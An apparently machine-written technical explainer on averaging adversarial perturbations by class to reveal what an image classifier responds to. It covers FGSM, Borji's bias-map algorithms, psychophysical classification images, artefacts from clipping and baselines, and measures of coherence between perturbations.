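# Averaging adversarial perturbations by class to find what an image classifier is sensitive to

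## What class-averaged perturbations are and where they come from

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9. A small, deliberately computed change to the pixels can make it return a different class. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and the perturbation is the difference between it and the original input. A class-averaged perturbation is the mean of many such perturbations for one class, or for one pair of source and target classes (the classes before and after the change). Averaging keeps what the perturbations share and cancels what is particular to a single picture, so the mean may show a direction in the space of inputs to which the classifier responds systematically.

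The method combines attacks on neural networks with an older technique for finding out what a human observer looks for in a noisy picture. There is little direct evidence for it. Borji (2020) combined the two in *Adversarial examples are useful too!* and tested the result only on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Claims about photographs or larger networks rest mostly on related work.

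### From pixels to class scores

In the example of Stanford's *CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2* (2025), a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier turns that list into ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. The simplest classifier of this kind is linear:

$$f(x, W) = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $b$, the bias term, is a list of constants, one per class. Johnson (2022), in *Lecture 3*, gives an example with three classes (cat, dog and ship) and a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights in the cat row are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results gives 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 = −97.9. The classifier then adds the constant for cat.

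The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each giving how fast the score rises when its pixel rises and the others stay fixed. For Johnson's classifier, the gradient of the cat score is the cat row. Raising the fourth pixel by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 0.5. This holds for any picture because the weights do not depend on the picture.

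A deep network passes the pixels through many layers, and its scores are no longer weighted sums. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get round this by treating the network as linear in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$. They write the score of class $c$ as

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

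so that the gradient $w$ does the work of the weight row, but only for images close to $I_0$. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole list. A large entry, positive or negative, marks a pixel that needs little change to move the score a lot.

### How an attack uses the gradient

An attacker can follow the gradient directly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the perturbation as

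$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

and adds it to the input. $J$ is the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower and that measures how badly the output fits the label $y$; $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down. In this form the attack is untargeted: it raises the loss for the true label and accepts whatever class comes out. A targeted attack aims at one chosen class. It uses the loss for that class as the label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

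In Johnson's four-pixel example, an attacker who wants a higher cat score can use the negative of that score as the loss. This is simpler than the usual training loss because it leaves out the other classes. With $\epsilon = 1$, the targeted step raises the first, third and fourth pixels by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The pixels become 57, 230, 25 and 3, and the cat score rises from −97.9 to −95.1. The gain of 2.8 is the sum of the absolute values of the four weights.

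This gain is small, but it grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ pixels, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The four weights above average 0.7, so with the same average and the same step per pixel, a picture of 3,072 numbers would gain about 2,150. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they changed the decision of the network GoogLeNet with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they used a much larger step of 0.25, and a simple classifier's error rate reached 99.9%. People can still read the altered digits, since an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink.

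Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The attack still works, but later evidence weakened this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's assumption that an input and its FGSM example lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The sum above therefore explains why tiny changes are enough to fool a linear classifier, but it is only a rough guide to a deep one.

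### Whether one change works on many inputs

An attack gives one perturbation for one picture. The average addresses a different question: is there a change to the input that pushes many different inputs towards, or away from, the same class? If $x_i$ are $N$ inputs of source class $s$ and $x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}$ are their adversarial versions aimed at target class $t$, the class-averaged perturbation is

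$$\bar{\delta}_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}} - x_i\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a two-class linear model to tell 3s from 7s. Its gradient always points along the same weights, so every 3 receives the same perturbation and every 7 receives the reverse. With a step of 0.25, these perturbations raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Averaging adds nothing in this case because any single perturbation already equals the class mean, unless the attack has to trim pixels that run past black or white. In a deep network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the perturbations for two 3s may be similar or quite different, and their similarity has to be measured.

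Several papers have studied related questions without using class averages. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) computed input directions separately for each target class and linked the directions that attacks exploit to those a network uses to classify. If that link is general, we can learn about ordinary classification as well as attacks from a shared perturbation. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) collected the perturbations for the MNIST test images in one matrix and looked for a common direction, but found none in models that had also trained on adversarial examples. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) searched for one pattern per class and reported that each kept its effect when applied to different images. A shared direction therefore exists in some models but not others, and should not be assumed in advance.

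### Classification images

The averaging part of the method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, dates it to 1965, when a graduate student in a hearing laboratory set out to record the noise from a tone-detection experiment and look for features of the noise that correlated with the listener's answers. The first recordings were useless because the tones were too faint to find in them. A simpler experiment worked, and in 1971 Ahumada and Lovell used the same idea with computer-generated sounds.

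The first visual version followed in 1996. One observer, AJA, completed 1,600 trials, judging whether two short lines, side by side, were level or one pixel apart. An ideal observer would need only the right-hand line, since the left one never moved, but the resulting image showed that AJA compared the two. The technique is appealing because it recovers what an observer uses, which may differ from what the task requires.

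The procedure goes as follows. On each trial the experimenter shows picture 1 or picture 2 with fresh random noise on top, and the observer answers "1" or "2". Afterwards the experimenter sorts the noise patterns, without the pictures, into four piles according to what was shown and what the observer answered, and averages each pile. The classification image combines the four averages:

$$c = \left(\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}\right) - \left(\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21}\right)$$

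The first index is the picture shown and the second is the answer, so $\bar{n}^{12}$ is the average noise on trials where the observer saw picture 1 and answered "2". Extra light in the bright areas of $c$ favoured the answer "2", and extra light in the dark areas favoured "1".

Ahumada proves why this works for a linear observer, one who compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. Any noise pattern splits into a part that lies along the observer's weights and a part at right angles to them. Only the first part can affect the answer, so when the trials are sorted by answer, the second part still averages out to zero. The mean noise in each group is therefore a multiple of the weights, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and subtracting one mean from the other recovers the weights up to scale. Mistakes carry more information per trial than correct answers. By Ahumada's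 formula, if an observer gets one trial in ten wrong for a given picture, the expected noise average over the errors is nine times as strong as the average over the correct trials.

The proof assumes a linear observer and Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Ahumada knew that real observers may not be linear. In the early hearing experiments, listeners had weighted frequencies differently when a tone was present, which contradicted the simplest linear model. The technique still spread, and by the time of the review *Classification images* (2011) it was widely used to study vision.

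### From human observers to networks

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, used noise alone, without any real pictures. They drew 150,000 random points in a feature space, the set of numbers that a vision program computes from an image, and turned each point back into an image. They then paid online workers to mark the images that looked like a car, though none contained one. The average of the marked points, minus the average of the rest, looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. When the task was to find sports balls, the result resembled a red ball for workers in India and a brown or orange one for workers in the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed this difference to cricket in India and to American football and basketball in the United States.

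In this literature, "bias" means a systematic tendency to respond to certain inputs in a certain way. It does not mean unfair treatment of people, though such a tendency could lead to that in some applications. In a footnote to *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) warn against confusing it with the bias term $b$ of a network layer.

Borji and Lin, who describe the work of Vondrick and colleagues as perhaps the closest to their own, used a neural network as the observer. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy, fed it a million images of pure noise and averaged the images by the digit the network assigned. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8, which is a bias in the sense above. They also averaged gradients of the loss over the MNIST training images, which is closer to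 a class-averaged perturbation than averaging noise is, but they drew few conclusions from the results.

Using noise requires only the network's answers, but it is inefficient. When Borji and Lin sent a million structured noise images through a large ImageNet network, it assigned none of them to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so those classes had no average. The effects of random pixel changes also mostly cancel out. In the example of 3,072 weights, if each weight had magnitude 0.7, moving every pixel up or down by 1 at random would typically shift the score by about 39, whereas the attack shifts it by 2,150. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a 2023 paper, found the same imbalance in trained networks. Random perturbations had to be far larger than adversarial ones to change a decision, apparently because the boundary between classes is close to an image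 in only one or a few directions.

Borji (2020) replaced the random noise with adversarial attacks. He applied FGSM repeatedly, in small steps towards a target class, starting from blank images, noise or real digits, and then averaged the results by the class the network gave them. He wanted to find backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a network during training. He calls the approach system identification, the engineering term for working out what a system does from its inputs and outputs, and reports that 10,000 samples were enough, whereas the noise method had needed millions.

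Using adversarial perturbations instead of noise saves computation, but less than those figures suggest. Each of the 10,000 samples typically took ten gradient steps, so the total was nearer 100,000 passes through the network. Borji and Lin had found that noise maps on MNIST begin to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. The attack also requires access to the network's gradients, which an outsider often lacks. Ahumada's proof does not apply to these perturbations, because it requires noise drawn independently of the observer, and an attack builds each perturbation from the network's own gradient.

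Borji also averaged something slightly different from the quantity defined above. His "bias map" is the mean of the adversarial examples themselves, and since an adversarial example is the input plus the perturbation,

$$\text{mean adversarial example} = \text{mean input} + \text{mean perturbation}$$

The two averages differ only by a constant shade of grey when the starting image is blank. When the attack starts from real digits, the map for a class also contains the average of the starting digits, so part of any shape in it comes from the data rather than the attack.

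## Computing the averages

To compute class averages, an analyst chooses starting inputs, attacks them, sorts the results into groups, averages each group, subtracts a baseline and displays the result as a map. Some choices made during these steps can add shapes to the map that the attack did not produce. Borji gives two versions of the procedure.

### Borji's two algorithms

Algorithm I works through the classes one at a time. For each target class it takes a number of inputs and changes each one by the targeted form of FGSM:

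$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}})\right)\right)$$

The clip function keeps the change to each pixel within a set limit. Borji repeats the step, usually ten times, then feeds the result to the network and groups it by the class the network predicts, which may not be the target. He then averages the results in each class, which gives ten maps for the ten digits.

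A map from Algorithm I shows what leads into a class but not which class the change leads out of. Algorithm II adds a source class and uses the difference between two losses:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \left(J(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}}) - J(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{source}})\right)\right)\right)$$

The source class here is only a label in the formula, as Borji notes in a footnote, so the picture doesn't have to belong to that class. For example, the attack can push a picture of a 3, or a blank picture, away from 8 and towards 9. Borji runs the attack for every ordered pair of different classes, which makes 90 pairs for the ten digits, then groups the results by source and predicted class and averages again.

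The difference of losses becomes simpler if $J$ is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. To get that probability, the network takes the exponential of the label's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The sum is the same in both losses, so it cancels:

$$J(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}}) - J(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{source}}) = S_{\mathrm{source}}(x) - S_{\mathrm{target}}(x)$$

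Algorithm II therefore widens the gap between two scores. The other eight have no influence on the step, so a third class can end up with the highest score. Algorithm I keeps the sum, so its step raises the target score and lowers the scores of whichever classes are currently ahead.

The formula also provides a check on the code. Swapping source and target reverses the sign of the difference, so before clipping, the first step from 8 to 9 must be the exact negative of the first step from 9 to 8 on the same picture. If it isn't, the code has a bug. From the second step on, the two attacks compute their gradients at different images, so their steps need not be opposites.

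### Choosing the inputs

Borji started from blank images, white noise and real digits without their labels. A blank image adds no shape of its own, but it provides only one starting point. It is also far from any picture the network normally receives, so the gradient there may have little to do with the gradient at a real digit. White noise provides any number of different starting points, and their average is nearly uniform grey, but it is just as far from real pictures.

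A strong reason to prefer real pictures is that they give gradients in the region where people use the network. Psychologists found a similar advantage in experiments with people. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments that showed noise alone typically needed thousands of trials per participant, and laying the noise over a blurred base image cut this to several hundred. The drawback of a real starting picture is that its own shape can appear in the map.

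If the question is how the network treats real pictures, the main run should start from real pictures, with the same number from each class. A second run that starts from noise is a useful control, because a shape that appears in both runs cannot come from the average of the pictures.

### Running the attack

An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of its current class. The results tend to fall into whichever class is easiest to reach, so some pairs of classes collect many images and others none. A targeted attack lets the analyst fill every pair. Borji writes that his procedure works with either kind, though both of his formulas are targeted. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes targeting either the least likely class for the image, according to the network, or a random class. Choosing targets at random or taking each class in turn suits averaging better, because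 the least likely class depends on the image and some pairs might never come up.

A single step requires computing only one gradient, and it is easy to interpret because the perturbation is the sign of the gradient at the original picture. But it fools the network less often than repeated small steps do. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for single-step FGSM, with step sizes from 2 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Repeated small steps towards the least likely class fooled the network in more than 99% of cases.

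*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) sets the number of steps to $\min(\epsilon + 4, 1.25\epsilon)$, where each step changes a pixel by 1 and $\epsilon$ is the largest total change allowed. For $\epsilon = 8$, this gives ten steps. A pixel that always changed in the same direction would reach the limit in eight steps, and the other two allow some room for pixels that reverse direction.

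The limit is the job of the clip function. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, writes it out for a pixel with original value $x$ and current value $x'$:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon(x') = \min\left\{255,\; x + \epsilon,\; \max\left\{0,\; x - \epsilon,\; x'\right\}\right\}$$

This keeps the pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the range an image can store. Borji uses $\epsilon$ for the size of each step, which he sets to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and writes "clip" without defining it, so his settings can be read in two ways. If clipping only keeps pixels between 0 and 1, ten steps of 0.1 can turn a black pixel white, so even his smallest setting allows large perturbations. At 0.9, two steps are enough, and the adversarial examples become nearly black and white. If clipping also keeps pixels within $\epsilon$ of the original, no pixel moves by more than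 0.1 at the smallest setting. Papers that publish such maps should give the step size, the number of steps and the total limit separately.

### Grouping the results

Borji groups the images by predicted class, which follows the logic of classification images and guarantees that the network assigns every image in a group to that class. Grouping by intended target instead keeps the groups equal in size and includes failed attacks.

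When real pictures are grouped by prediction, most of the pictures in a group can be ones that belonged to that class before the attack. Suppose that Algorithm I attacks 1,000 digits for each of ten targets, 100 digits from each class, that the attack succeeds on 20% of the pictures not already in the target class, and that a picture keeps its class when the attack fails. The group for class 8 then contains 100 eights whose target was 8, 720 eights on which the attack failed, and 180 other digits on which it succeeded, so 82% of the group are eights. In general, if the attack succeeds with probability $p$, the share is $1 - 0.9p$, which is small only when the attack nearly always succeeds.

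The piles can also differ enormously in size. Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The network assigned 484,047 of them to one class and 3 to another. An average of 3 images is little more than noise, but it is displayed at the same size as the average of 484,047.

It is best to store the true class, the target and the prediction for every attack, so that the perturbations can later be grouped by any combination of these. A sensible main map averages the perturbations for each pair of true class and target, and is reported with the success rate. A second map averages only the perturbations from successful attacks. If the two maps differ clearly, the result depends on which pictures were easy to attack.

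### Averaging perturbations instead of examples

Borji's bias map is the mean adversarial example, so it includes both the mean input and the mean perturbation. Only the mean perturbation reflects the network's sensitivity.

Take two pictures of the same class, with four pixels each and values from 0 to 1, and an attack that moves every pixel by 0.1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
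| First picture | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second picture | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First perturbation | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Second perturbation | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mean input | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean perturbation | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mean adversarial example | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two attacks change pixels 3 and 4 in the same direction, but their changes to pixels 1 and 2 cancel out, so the mean perturbation is nonzero only at pixels 3 and 4. The mean adversarial example is bright at pixels 1 and 2 and dark at pixels 3 and 4, which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that pixels 1 and 2 matter most to the network.

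On MNIST the mistake is easy to make because the mean input looks convincing. If the steps are small and most attacks fail, the images grouped under class 8 are mostly slightly altered eights, and their average is the ordinary mean image of an 8. The map would look much the same for a network with different sensitivities. Borji found his maps "more enticing" when he started from real data, especially with the smallest step. A larger share of mean input in the maps would have the same effect, though how large that share was depends on what his clip function did.

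A numerical test can have the same problem. Borji and Lin used their noise maps as templates, assigning each test digit to the class whose map had the largest dot product with it (the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products). This classified 25.8% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Using the mean image of each digit as the template, with no network involved, classified 63.1% correctly. A bias map that contains the mean digit could therefore score well on this test even if the attack contributed nothing.

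Classification images avoid the problem because only the noise is averaged. Adversarial perturbations can be averaged the same way, since storing $x_i^{\mathrm{adv}} - x_i$ takes one extra line of code.

If only the average of the adversarial examples is available, subtracting the mean of the original inputs in the same group gives the mean perturbation. When the groups depend on the prediction, this mean is neither the mean of the whole data set nor that of the class, and subtracting either of those instead leaves a faint image of a digit.

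### Clipping and identical inputs

Some artefacts remain after averaging. A black pixel has the minimum value, 0. If the attack would darken it, the clip function resets it to 0 and the recorded perturbation is 0, the same as for a pixel that has no effect on the decision. A map from a black input can therefore show where adding ink helps the target class, but not where it hurts. Borji does not give the grey level of his blank image. If it was black, like the background of MNIST, his maps from blank images have this limitation.

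Clipping can also create false evidence of a preference. Suppose a pixel is black in every picture, and the attack tries to brighten it by 0.1 in half of them and darken it by 0.1 in the other half. The mean change would be 0 without clipping, but clipping removes the darkening and raises the mean to +0.05, which looks like a weak but consistent preference for ink. Most of an MNIST picture is background, so this affects real digits as well as blank images.

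If the starting image is a uniform mid-grey of 0.5, each pixel can get lighter or darker, although it can still reach 0 or 1 after five steps of 0.1. For real pictures, the simplest remedy is to also record the steps before clipping. The average of the unclipped steps shows the changes computed from the gradient, and the clipped average shows the changes made to the network's input, so any difference between them is due to clipping.

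Averaging also adds nothing when the inputs are blank, because FGSM is deterministic. The same starting image, network, target and settings always give the same result, so a thousand blank images attacked towards ten targets, 100 for each, produce only ten different images. Each target's average is identical to any one of its 100 results, so nothing has cancelled. The variation between those results is zero, so it cannot show how reliable the average is.

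Borji's comparison seems to contradict this. He computed maps from a single blank image and from 100 of them, using the same step size and ten iterations both times, and writes in the caption that increasing the number of samples "does change the outcome". The procedure he describes cannot produce a difference. The network he lists has no dropout, which switches off units at random and could have made the copies differ. The simplest explanation is that the caption is missing the word "not", but there could also be a source of randomness he does not mention. Either way, extra blank images help only if they differ, for example in grey level or through a little added noise.

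### Scaling, baseline and display

Perturbations can be averaged as they are, reduced to their signs, or scaled to the same length. Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so their perturbations vary in size from picture to picture. A raw average then gives the most weight to the pictures whose classification was hardest to change. Dividing each perturbation by its length gives every picture equal weight.

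Using signs alone also counts every pixel equally, which is less desirable. In Johnson's example, the cat weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with signs +, −, + and +. The third pixel looks as important as the fourth, although its weight is only a twentieth as large. Single-step FGSM always has this defect. Averaging the gradients themselves, each scaled to length one, gives a finer picture that is worth comparing with the FGSM map.

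In *AEVA*, a method for detecting backdoors, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) scaled perturbations differently for display. They divided the absolute value of each pixel by the sum of the absolute values over the image, so that every perturbation added up to 1. This suits their purpose of finding sharp peaks in single perturbations. A class average, however, needs positive and negative values to cancel, so any absolute values should be taken after averaging.

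Next comes the baseline. With two possible answers the choice is easy, since each average can serve as the baseline for the other, as in Ahumada's formula. With $K$ classes, the closest equivalent is to take the mean perturbation $\bar{\delta}_t$ for target class $t$ and subtract the mean over all the target classes:

$$d_t = \bar{\delta}_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{\delta}_k$$

Subtracting the mean over all ten classes removes whatever the attacks have in common, such as the general brightening that clipping causes on black backgrounds. But it can also create misleading values. If a pixel has a mean perturbation of 0.1 for class 9 and 0 for the other nine digits, subtraction leaves 0.09 for class 9 and −0.01 for each of the others. The negative values wrongly suggest that the attacks for those digits darken the pixel, when on average they leave it unchanged. It is therefore safer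 to show the maps both before and after subtraction. Another possible baseline is the map of a reference model believed to be clean, which Borji used in his search for backdoors.

Maps meant to be compared need the same colour scale, symmetric around zero, with a neutral colour for zero. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit each map's own range, so a map whose largest value is 0.003 looks as vivid as one that reaches 0.1, and leftover noise looks like structure. It helps to print the percentage of images that fell into the class above each map, as Borji did, along with the number of images and the map's largest value.

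### How many samples are enough

If a single-step attack has no consistent direction at a pixel, it moves that pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ with equal chance, and the mean over $N$ independent pictures typically differs from zero by $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and Borji's 1,000 samples per class, this is about 0.003, so a mean of that size cannot be distinguished from noise. With 100 samples the figure is 0.01. Halving the noise takes four times as many pictures, but more pictures do not help if the perturbations have low coherence, meaning they have little in common.

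Borji's total of 10,000 samples for ten classes is for Algorithm I. Algorithm II has 90 pairs, so using 1,000 samples for each pair and ten steps for each sample would take 900,000 gradient computations. That is close to the million noise images that Borji and Lin used, and a gradient takes more computation than a prediction because it also needs a backward pass.

Computing time is seldom an obstacle for small images. Borji and Lin ran a million 32-by-32-pixel noise images through ResNet152, a 152-layer network, in two and a quarter minutes on one graphics processor, and through a much smaller network in 13 seconds. The number of samples matters more when each query costs money or the observer is a person.

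That last case led to structured noise, which is random but built from the statistics of real pictures. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2014), in *Visual Noise from Natural Scene Statistics Reveals Human Scene Category Representations*, point out that even a small image has tens of thousands of pixels and that white noise would need hundreds of thousands of trials to cover the possibilities. They described 4,200 photographs of scenes using Gabor wavelets, small striped patches of different sizes and orientations, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of wavelets that varied most across the photographs. They made each noise image by setting the first 900 components to random values. An algorithm kept and recombined the noise images that observers preferred, and five people arrived at a picture of a typical street after between 853 and 1,801 trials.

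Borji and Lin used the same kind of noise for networks, without the recombining algorithm. For MNIST, they fitted 960 wavelets to the 60,000 training digits and kept 250 components. With a million samples, accuracy in the template test rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell slightly, from 23.7% to 21.7%. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, but stopped training so early that its output contained only faint traces of digits. When they used this output as noise, about 100 samples were enough.

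These savings come partly from the data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but structured noise with 250 components can vary in at most 250 independent ways, all learned from real digits, and so can an average of such images. If the network responds to something that looks like no digit, the map may not show it. The autoencoder's output raises a similar doubt. If an accurate classifier sorts faint digits, the average of each group is a digit, whatever features the classifier relied on. Greene and colleagues measured how closely the noise resembles a real scene before any observer has made a choice. They compared 10,000 random noise images with a photograph of a street that was not among the 4,200, and one in twenty had a correlation of 0.68 or more with it.

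When the noise pixels vary together, the average can be partly corrected. For a linear observer with weights $w$ and Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together), the average noise is proportional to $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$, so the map shows the weights blurred by the structure of the noise. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, a study of human vision, undoes the blur by multiplying each noise pattern by the inverse of $\Sigma$ before averaging. Borji and Lin give an equivalent formula when discussing single neurons but do not mention applying it to their structured-noise maps. No correction can recover the weights along directions that the noise never contained.

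## What an average shows and when perturbations cancel

For a linear classifier, such as the one that told 3s from 7s, averaging adds nothing because every picture of a class gets the same perturbation, apart from clipping. With more than two classes this still holds for Algorithm II, which follows the difference between two rows of weights:

$$\nabla_x \left(S_t - S_s\right) = w_t - w_s$$

When there are more than two classes, the perturbation from Algorithm I varies from picture to picture. The algorithm moves each picture along $w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the fixed row of weights for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for that picture. If the target is 8, a picture that the classifier confidently takes for a 3 moves along $w_8 - w_3$, and one that it takes for a 5 moves along $w_8 - w_5$. Averaging the two directions gives a blend that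 may match neither. Sorting the pictures by source class before averaging removes most of this blending.

### A shared part and a remainder

For a deep network and a fixed pair of classes, we can write the perturbation of picture $i$ as

$$\delta_i = \mu + r_i$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all the pictures we could have drawn and $r_i$ is whatever is particular to this one. The remainders average to zero by definition. The mean of $n$ perturbations is $\mu$ plus the mean of $n$ remainders, and if the pictures are independent draws, its expected squared length is

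$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{\delta}\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|r\|^2}{n}$$

The leftover part therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the leftover part of a typical perturbation has length 4. In the mean of 16 perturbations, both parts have length 1. In the mean of 1,600, the leftover part has length 0.1.

This split holds for any network, so it doesn't prove that a shared direction exists. If the perturbations have nothing in common, $\mu$ is zero and the average fades towards grey as $n$ grows. The shared part also depends on the population of pictures, so replacing half the upright digits with slanted ones may change $\mu$ even if the network stays the same.

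Theory gives some reason to expect similar gradients at different inputs. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most two-layer networks behave mostly linearly over vast regions of the input space. Two images in the same region would therefore receive nearly the same perturbation. But the proof is for networks with random weights, and it may not apply once training has changed those weights.

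### Coherence

Coherence measures how much the perturbations have in common. Divide each perturbation by its length to get $u_i = \delta_i / \|\delta_i\|$, average these, and take the length of the result:

$$R = \left\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \right\|$$

$R$ is 1 if all the perturbations point the same way and near 0 if they cancel. To see what it depends on, write out its square as a sum over all pairs:

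$$R^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i \cdot u_j$$

The $n$ terms that pair a perturbation with itself each equal 1. The other $n(n-1)$ terms are cosines between different perturbations, and if $c$ is their mean,

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) c$$

The term $1/n$ is there even when the perturbations are unrelated, so coherence is always too high in small samples:

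| Number of perturbations | $R$ if unrelated ($c = 0$) | $R$ if $c = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The two cases look much the same with 10 perturbations but differ by a factor of seven with 1,000. Groups of different sizes should therefore be compared by $c$. Solving the same formula for $c$ gives $c = (nR^2 - 1)/(n - 1)$.

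If every perturbation has length one, $c$ is the expected dot product of two independent perturbations, which equals the squared length of the part they share. A $c$ of 0.05 therefore means that the shared part carries about 5% of the squared length, and the other 95% differs from picture to picture. A map made by averaging 1,000 such perturbations would stand out clearly from noise but leave out nearly everything the attack did to any one picture.

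$R$ is also the average cosine between the individual perturbations and the direction of their mean. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. If the perturbations follow the gradient and the network stays roughly linear over the step, moving a picture along the average direction typically changes the score gap 0.22 times as much as moving it the same distance along its own gradient. A step along the average direction would have to be about 4.5 times as long to produce the same change.

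On black backgrounds, clipping creates a false preference for ink, which can also make coherence misleadingly high. If an attack on a black picture moves each pixel up or down at random, about half the pixels rise and clipping keeps the rest at 0. Two such perturbations share about half of their raised pixels, so their cosine is about 0.5. This gives a coherence of about 0.71, even though the attack has no preferred direction. For MNIST, coherence should therefore be computed from the unclipped steps.

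### A pixel that cancels out

An average can also miss the pixel to which a model is most sensitive. Consider a score that depends on two pixels (standardised, so that values can be negative):

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2$$

Its gradient is $(1, 2x_2)$. Suppose half of the pictures have $x_2 = 1$ and the other half have $x_2 = -1$. The gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and their mean is $(1, 0)$. The average map shows only the first pixel, although the score is twice as sensitive to the second pixel at every picture in the data. More samples don't help, because the second entries cancel exactly in the shared part $\mu$.

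Something similar could happen with a classifier that classifies both white digits on black and black digits on white. Brightening a stroke strengthens a white digit and weakens a black one, so the perturbations for the two kinds of image would have opposite signs along the stroke. Their average there would be near zero, even though the classifier is sensitive to those pixels.

Coherence does not clearly show the cancellation here. The two unit gradients have a cosine of $(1 - 4)/5 = -0.6$. With many pictures split evenly between the two kinds, the mean cosine is 0.2 and the coherence is 0.45. This is about twice the 0.22 in the earlier example, even though 80% of each gradient's squared length lies along the pixel that cancels.

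### Principal directions

The cancellation comes from the signs, and multiplying each gradient by itself removes them. The matrix of second moments averages the products of every pair of pixels:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \delta_i^{\top}$$

In the example, the two gradients give

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

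The entry for the second pixel is 4 and the entry for the first is 1, so the more sensitive pixel now has the larger entry. In general, the important directions are combinations of pixels. They are the eigenvectors of $M$, called the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the perturbations along its direction. A singular value decomposition of a table whose rows are the perturbations gives the same directions.

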